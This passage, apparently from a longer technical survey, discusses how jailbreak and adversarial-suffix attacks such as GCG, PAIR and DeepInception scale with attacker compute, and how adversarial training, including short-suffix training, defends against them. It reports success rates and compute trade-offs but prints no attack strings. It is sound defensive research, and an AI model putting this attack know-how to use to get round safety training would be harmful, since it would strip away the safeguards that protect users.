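The fraction ρ/(1 − ρ) is the odds of success, so doubling the computation multiplies the odds by 2ᵃ. For GCG on Spam, a was roughly between 1 and 1.8, depending on the model. With a = 1.5, doubling the computation raises the success rate from 2% to 5.5%.

When a is smaller, the attacker gains less from searching longer. For every tenfold increase in model size, a fell by 0.42 on IMDB and by 0.33 on Helpful. Howe and colleagues found almost no relationship between a and model size on Spam and the two simple comparison tasks.

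After adversarial training, attack success still rose smoothly with attack compute, but from a lower starting point. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of the model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. Further search helped the attacker at every level of attack compute.

### Fewer examples but more compute

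Adversarial training ran in rounds. In each round, the program did the following:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG, using the current model, and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the unaltered training data, with at most 800 from the pool. Once the pool is large enough, favour recent attacks and those with a high loss.
3. Train the model on these 1,000 examples.

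The GCG search grew from eight steps in the early rounds to 64 by the end, because short searches rarely fooled the more robust models. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models were more sample-efficient, needing fewer rounds and so fewer attacked examples to reach a given robustness. But they used more compute to reach the same robustness, because each pass through a larger model requires more computation. For example, a model ten times as large that needs half as many rounds still uses five times as much compute.

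A developer with a fixed budget and a simple classification task could therefore get more robustness from a small model. Sample efficiency matters more when attacked examples are scarce, for instance if people have to write them.

### The offence–defence plot

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate against the compute spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, and both show compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute. A straight line on such a plot means:

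A = k · Tˢ

Here T is the training compute, A is the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate, k is a constant and s is the slope. If s is 1, doubling T doubles A. On Spam, s was below 1 for every model size, so the attacker could keep the same success rate while increasing compute by a smaller factor than the defender.

The table shows what happens when both sides repeatedly double their compute. It uses a made-up slope of 0.5 and assumes a = 1.5 for the attack. All amounts are multiples of each side's starting compute.

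| Doublings | Defender spends | Attacker needs for 2% | Attacker spends | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 14% |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 256 | 57% |

After eight doublings of the defender's training compute, an attacker who kept the original budget would almost never succeed. But an attacker who matches each doubling gets steadily further ahead.

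Even with a slope of 1, the two sides could spend very different amounts of compute. On Spam, adversarial training took roughly 0.01% to 1% of pretraining compute, while an attack on one example took between a hundred-millionth and a millionth of it, about ten thousand times less than the training. But the developer trains only once, while the attacker has to spend compute again on each new text.

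### Could larger models favour the defender?

The lines for larger models lie higher and further left on the plot. This means that when defence uses the same share of pretraining compute, attacking a larger model takes a larger share than attacking a smaller one. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

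This is a long extrapolation from limited data. The largest model in the plot has 6.7 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models. The number of rounds also fell with model size, from 60 for the smallest model to a minimum of five. By this rule, the models with 2.6 and 6.7 billion weights had five rounds each, so their lines have very few points. Each point is also uncertain, because a 2% success rate on 500 test examples is only about ten successful attacks.

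Other results in the same paper fit the extrapolation poorly. Larger models that started with an advantage kept it during adversarial training but didn't increase it. Differences between sizes were also less clear for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia.

The plot also applies only if the attacker uses the same attack as in training. When Howe and colleagues inserted the adversarial tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, larger models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When they put the tokens at the start, training on suffixes gave no model reliable protection. A real attacker can choose an unfamiliar attack, and the slopes were even less favourable to the defender under such attacks.

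Finally, the horizontal axis leaves out the compute needed to pretrain a larger model. For Pythia, ten times as many weights means ten times as much pretraining compute. A developer who is building a larger model anyway gets the added robustness with no extra pretraining, but building one just to defend a spam filter would take a lot of compute.

### How strong must the training attack be?

Even an eight-step GCG search on 200 examples, with 128 candidates per step, takes about 70 times as much computation as training on 1,000 examples if the program runs the model on the whole text for each candidate. Reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the text reduces the ratio. A weaker search would also save a lot of computation, if the model still learned enough from it.

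The attack used in training can be somewhat weaker than the one used in testing. Models trained on searches of up to 64 GCG steps also resisted searches of 128 steps. Random tokens, however, were too weak an attack to train on. They lowered GCG's success rate from above 95% to below 75% on small models and helped larger models less.

The attack's strength can also be adjusted by changing the length of the adversarial suffix. Longer suffixes give the attacker more freedom but take more time and memory to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that the suffix length used in training needs to grow only with the square root of the attacker's suffix length. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the training suffix needs to become only twice as long.

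### The theorem on suffix length

The theory uses the same simplified model as Fu and Wang's later work on embedding attacks, with N solved examples in the prompt and d numbers in each input. Here the attacker adds M more solved examples and shifts each of their inputs by up to ε. M is M_train during training and M_test during testing.

The main result limits the trained model's average error under attack:

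error ≤ O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

The symbol O(…) omits constant factors. The last term contains the fourth power of √M_test / M_train, so it stays the same if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test.

The proof relies on the same strong assumptions as Fu and Wang's. It also assumes that the suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and that ε grows with √d.

When N = 100, d = 20, ε = √20 and the input coordinates are independent with variance 1, the full formula behind this result gives a bound of about 2,800 for a model trained without attacks and then attacked with 100 added examples. Against the same attack, the bound falls to 240 with 10 added examples in training, 67 with 20 and 40 with 100. Most of the improvement comes from the first 10 examples, although training with 10 still gives a bound six times as high as training with 100, the attack's full length.

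The theorem gives only a weak guarantee. In this example, a model that always answers zero has an average error of 10, and no attack can change its answer. The theorem's bound is always at least four times that error, however the model is trained. It therefore suggests how robustness might depend on length but doesn't prove that the trained model is better than one that always answers zero.

### Testing short suffixes on chat models

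Fu and colleagues trained five chat models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked each model with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using 100 harmful requests and five search methods. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in every test, including those with 120-token suffixes.

With GCG in both training and testing, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train on all five models, with correlations above 0.7. With other attacks, the pattern often disappeared. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST and close to zero for the three remaining attacks. Fu and colleagues explain that two of those three, AmpleGCG and a version of AutoDAN, almost never succeeded after training, so their success rates varied little.

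Even the strong correlations don't show that the square root is the right form. The success rate should rise with the length of the attack suffix and fall with the length of the suffixes used in training, so the plain ratio M_test / M_train would probably correlate with it too. The experiment is better evidence for the practical claim, that training on short suffixes protects against longer ones, than for the exact formula.

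The table gives the training time in hours for three of the models.

| Model | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 10.2 | 13.8 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 11.7 | 18.4 |

Training on 20-token suffixes instead of 50-token ones took about a third less time. For Vicuna, the times fit a fixed nine hours plus about 14 minutes per token, so shortening the suffix can't reduce training much below nine hours. A developer who would otherwise have trained on very long suffixes would save more, since 120 tokens would take about 36 hours at the same rate.

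Longer suffixes brought no clear benefit against PAIR's rewritten requests. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 53% after training on five-token suffixes, and was 42% with 20 tokens and 55% with 50. DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction, succeeded 76% of the time before training, 39% after training on five-token suffixes and 0% with 20 tokens. A developer worried about paraphrases would therefore do better to add different kinds of attack to the training than to lengthen the suffixes.

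Zhang and colleagues cite Fu and colleagues' work in support of continuous adversarial training. But Fu and colleagues trained only on discrete suffixes, so their result doesn't show how large an embedding perturbation has to be.

### What a cheaper inner loop would change

Suppose a new method reaches the same robustness with c times less training compute. The line on the offence–defence plot becomes:

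A = k · (c·T)ˢ = cˢ · k · Tˢ

On logarithmic axes, a c-fold saving in training compute shifts the line left by log c without changing its slope s. With a slope of 0.5, a 16-fold saving means that the attacker needs four times as much compute against the same training budget. In the earlier example, the attacker gains the same factor of four after both sides have doubled their compute four times, so the saving delays the attacker's advantage but doesn't remove it.

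Most of the savings from using fewer attack steps are probably of this kind. If the threefold saving from adaptive Frank–Wolfe training on CIFAR-10 applied here, an attacker would need about 1.7 times as much compute at a slope of 0.5. Replacing token search with embedding perturbations would move the line much further, because they take less than a hundredth as many passes per attack.

Howe and colleagues suggest that perturbing a model's internal vectors might also change the slope in the defender's favour. The amount of compute saved would have to grow as training continues, which is possible because their GCG search needed eight times as many steps by the end of training, whereas CAT always uses ten gradient steps. If ten steps remained enough as the model became more robust, the line would become steeper. But it would flatten if further training on perturbed embeddings stopped improving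 robustness to real text. Attackers can also adopt faster search methods, which would lower the whole line and cancel some of the defender's reduction in compute.
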